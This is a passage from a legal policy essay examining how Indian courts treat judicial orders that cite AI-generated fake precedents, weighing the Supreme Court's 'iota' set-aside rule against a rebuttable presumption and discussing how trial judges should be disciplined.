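### Whether one fake citation should be enough

The Supreme Court's main premise is integrity. A judge can't have read a case that doesn't exist, so citing one is good evidence that nobody checked that part of the order and a reason to doubt the rest. The losing party is also entitled to reasons the judge worked out from real law. If an appeal court later finds better reasons, the party may feel that the court was looking for a way to save the result.

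This premise is strongest when the decision depends on the judge's view of a witness or the right length of a sentence, because an appeal court can't easily reassess either from the written record. It is much weaker for a pure question of law, as in *Gummadi*. The legal point there was so well settled that the trial judge hardly needed an authority for it, and the High Court was at least as able as she was to state the law.

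The second premise is deterrence, but the rule mostly burdens the wrong people. The judge who relied on the fake case loses little more than some reputation when another court sets the order aside. In *Pooja Ramesh Singh*, the bank lost an order it had held for 22 months, although its lawyers apparently hadn't cited the fake authorities. A dishonest lawyer who expects to lose could even slip an invented case into their own submissions and, if the judge copies it, have a guaranteed ground of appeal. Courts should refuse to let a party benefit from its own fake citation, but the word "iota" allows no such exception.

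The best argument for the rule is that it is simple. The appeal court can check whether the case is in the law reports, without having to reconstruct what influenced the judge. The rule would still be unclear where a judge mentions a fake case only when summarising a lawyer's argument, or mistypes the year of a real one. Neither should count, because the court was concerned with reliance, but a losing party could argue that the fake case in the summary had entered "the decision-making process".

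The delay from unnecessary rehearings depends on how often tainted orders are wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that appeal courts find fake citations in 100 orders, of which 80 reached the right result. Under the "iota" rule, all 100 cases start again. Under Tilhari's test, the appeal court has to pick out the 20 wrong ones. If it finds 15, five litigants lose unfairly, but 80 cases avoid a pointless rehearing. Correcting those five results may not justify 80 rehearings, especially if each takes as long as Buckeye Trust's. The "iota" rule looks much better if judges who cite fake cases are usually wrong.

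The rule is hardest to defend when it applies to an acquittal. Suppose a trial judge hears all the evidence, acquits the accused and cites one invented case on the standard of proof. Read literally, the rule would require a court to set the acquittal aside if the prosecution appealed, and the accused might face a second trial because of something the judge did. Someone released on bail could face a similar problem. The judgment offers no way around this, though the Supreme Court would probably find one.

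It also gives judges a reason to keep quiet. A judge who reports her own fake citation forces the parties to start again, but if she says nothing, the judgment stands unless somebody checks. The Vijayawada judge admitted that she had used AI, and a month after the High Court accepted her report, the Supreme Court used the word "misconduct". The tax tribunal's recall order referred to "inadvertent errors" and didn't mention AI, and other judges may conclude that this wording is safer.

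A rebuttable presumption would keep most of the rule's benefits. The appeal court would hear both sides on the genuine authorities, then set the decision aside unless the party defending it could show that the result was still right. If the result depended on witnesses or discretion, a rehearing would normally follow. American courts have used a similar burden since *Chapman v. California* (1967), which requires the prosecution to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that a constitutional error in a criminal trial was harmless.

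Under this approach, the order in *Gummadi* would probably stand. In *Pooja Ramesh Singh*, the Supreme Court could have asked the appeal tribunal to rule on clause 8 instead of sending the case back to the beginning. An acquittal or a grant of bail should stand unless the prosecution shows that the result itself was wrong. This approach is more complicated than the "iota" rule, and some appeal courts would be too forgiving of their colleagues, but fewer people would have to repeat a case because of someone else's mistake.

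### Reasoning that leaves no trace

Every Indian case so far has started with somebody looking up a citation. Invented cases are unusually easy to detect because each has a name, year and page number that can be checked. If a judge asks a chatbot whether to refuse bail, adopts its argument and cites only real judgments, checking the citations may reveal nothing. The "iota" rule wouldn't apply, even though the chatbot may have influenced the decision far more than in *Gummadi*, where it apparently supplied only support for a settled point.

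The Chubut test is aimed at this problem, but it depends on luck. If Richeri had deleted one sentence, the appeal judges might have had no reason to ask who wrote the rest. Colombia's test requires the court to know when the judge consulted the chatbot, and in T-323 it knew because the judge had disclosed it. Courts will therefore mostly apply that test to judges who disclose their chatbot use.

This limitation will probably grow. As AI tools get better at retrieving real cases and more courts run automatic citation checks, fewer fake precedents will reach a judgment. The number of set-aside orders could then fall even as judges take more of their reasoning from AI, so a decline would not prove that judges are using it carefully.

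A party can still appeal on the text of the order alone if the reasons ignore an argument, misstate the evidence or would fit any bail application. These are good grounds of appeal whoever wrote the order. For other challenges, the appeal court needs the use record and, where there is reason for suspicion, the sealed log. The Cali case shows how useful such records can be, because the dispute depended on when a document had appeared in the digital file.

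### Accountability of the judge

Setting an order aside does not discipline the judge who wrote it. Regulation 8(1) of the draft published by the Supreme Court of India makes the judge solely accountable but doesn't name a sanction or a body to impose one, which leaves discipline to the existing service rules. The regulation bars judges from blaming the software only for a "palpably incorrect, illegal, or harmful decision", so it is unclear whether the bar covers a correct order with a fake citation. Regulation 43(6), by contrast, lets a court make any order it sees fit against a person who submits false AI material, so a lawyer can face an immediate penalty.

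Those rules bear mainly on trial judges. Article 235 of the Constitution gives each High Court control over the district judiciary, including discipline. For a High Court or Supreme Court judge, the main formal sanction is removal after a vote in Parliament, which would be far too severe for a bad citation. Trial judges, who have the heaviest caseloads and the least research help, are therefore the most exposed to discipline. In *Gadiya*, the Gujarat High Court upheld a customs order full of dubious authorities, but only the customs officer's conduct went to a disciplinary authority for consideration.

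The Supreme Court has also used two different words for the same conduct. In February, it called a decision based on fake judgments "misconduct". SCC Online's *AI-generated fake precedents* reported this less strongly, saying that such a decision "may amount to misconduct". In July, the same two judges reserved that word for advocates who cite unverified cases and called a judge's reliance on such cases "a serious lapse". They may have softened their view or not intended the difference. The defendants' lawyer in *Gummadi*, Sindoora VNL, told Pandit and Zaffar that "we have to see how far they are willing to take it."

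The word "misconduct" matters because misconduct is the normal ground for disciplinary proceedings. In *Krishna Prasad Verma v. State of Bihar* (2019), the Supreme Court protected a trial judge who had carelessly overlooked a High Court order in the file, holding that this negligence wasn't misconduct. An honest first mistake with a chatbot looks fairly similar. Read literally, the February wording would treat that mistake much more harshly than overlooking a real order, even though the oversight may do more damage.

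*Pooja Ramesh Singh* also directed its one disciplinary measure at the wrong group for that case. The judges called for "consequential action following accountability" and ordered the Bar Council to set up a committee on lawyers who submit fake precedents. But if the bank's affidavit is right, the tribunal itself found the six authorities. The judgment contains no direction about the tribunal members who wrote the order or the appeal tribunal members who repeated it.

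The High Court policies are stricter, at least as written. Kerala's allows disciplinary action for violations, and Bar and Bench's *Gujarat High Court bans use of AI by judges, court staff* reports that Gujarat's makes judges and officers personally liable for AI-assisted output. That presumably means discipline rather than damages, because an 1850 statute largely protects judges from civil suits over their judicial acts. Argentina may provide an early example of what follows an annulment. Chubut's highest court examined Richeri's conduct, and a report in the AI Incident Database describes the case as the first of its kind in the country to have disciplinary consequences.

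Discipline can threaten judicial independence even when the complaint is justified. A High Court hears appeals from its trial judges and also has great influence over their postings and promotions. If it can open an inquiry whenever an order contains an AI error, someone may check all the past citations of a judge who has annoyed a powerful litigant. Regulation 20(1)(i) forbids AI uses that compromise independent decision-making but doesn't limit how a superior may use the records of a judge's AI use. The Bangalore Principles require judges to be diligent, but they also protect judges' independence from judicial colleagues.

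High Courts could reduce the danger by separating discipline from review of the merits. The judges who hear the appeal would decide only whether the order stands. A separate panel would then examine what the trial judge did to verify the material, whether she had made the same mistake before, and whether she answered truthfully. It would not consider whether she should have granted the injunction. A first honest mistake should normally lead to training and perhaps a warning. Repeated failure to check could justify a reprimand, and lying about the use of AI is clearly misconduct.

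By that standard, the Vijayawada judge should not lose her career over four fake citations. The panel should also be able to fault the High Court. If a trial judge had no working legal database, no training and hundreds of pending files, punishing her alone would do little to prevent more fake citations.
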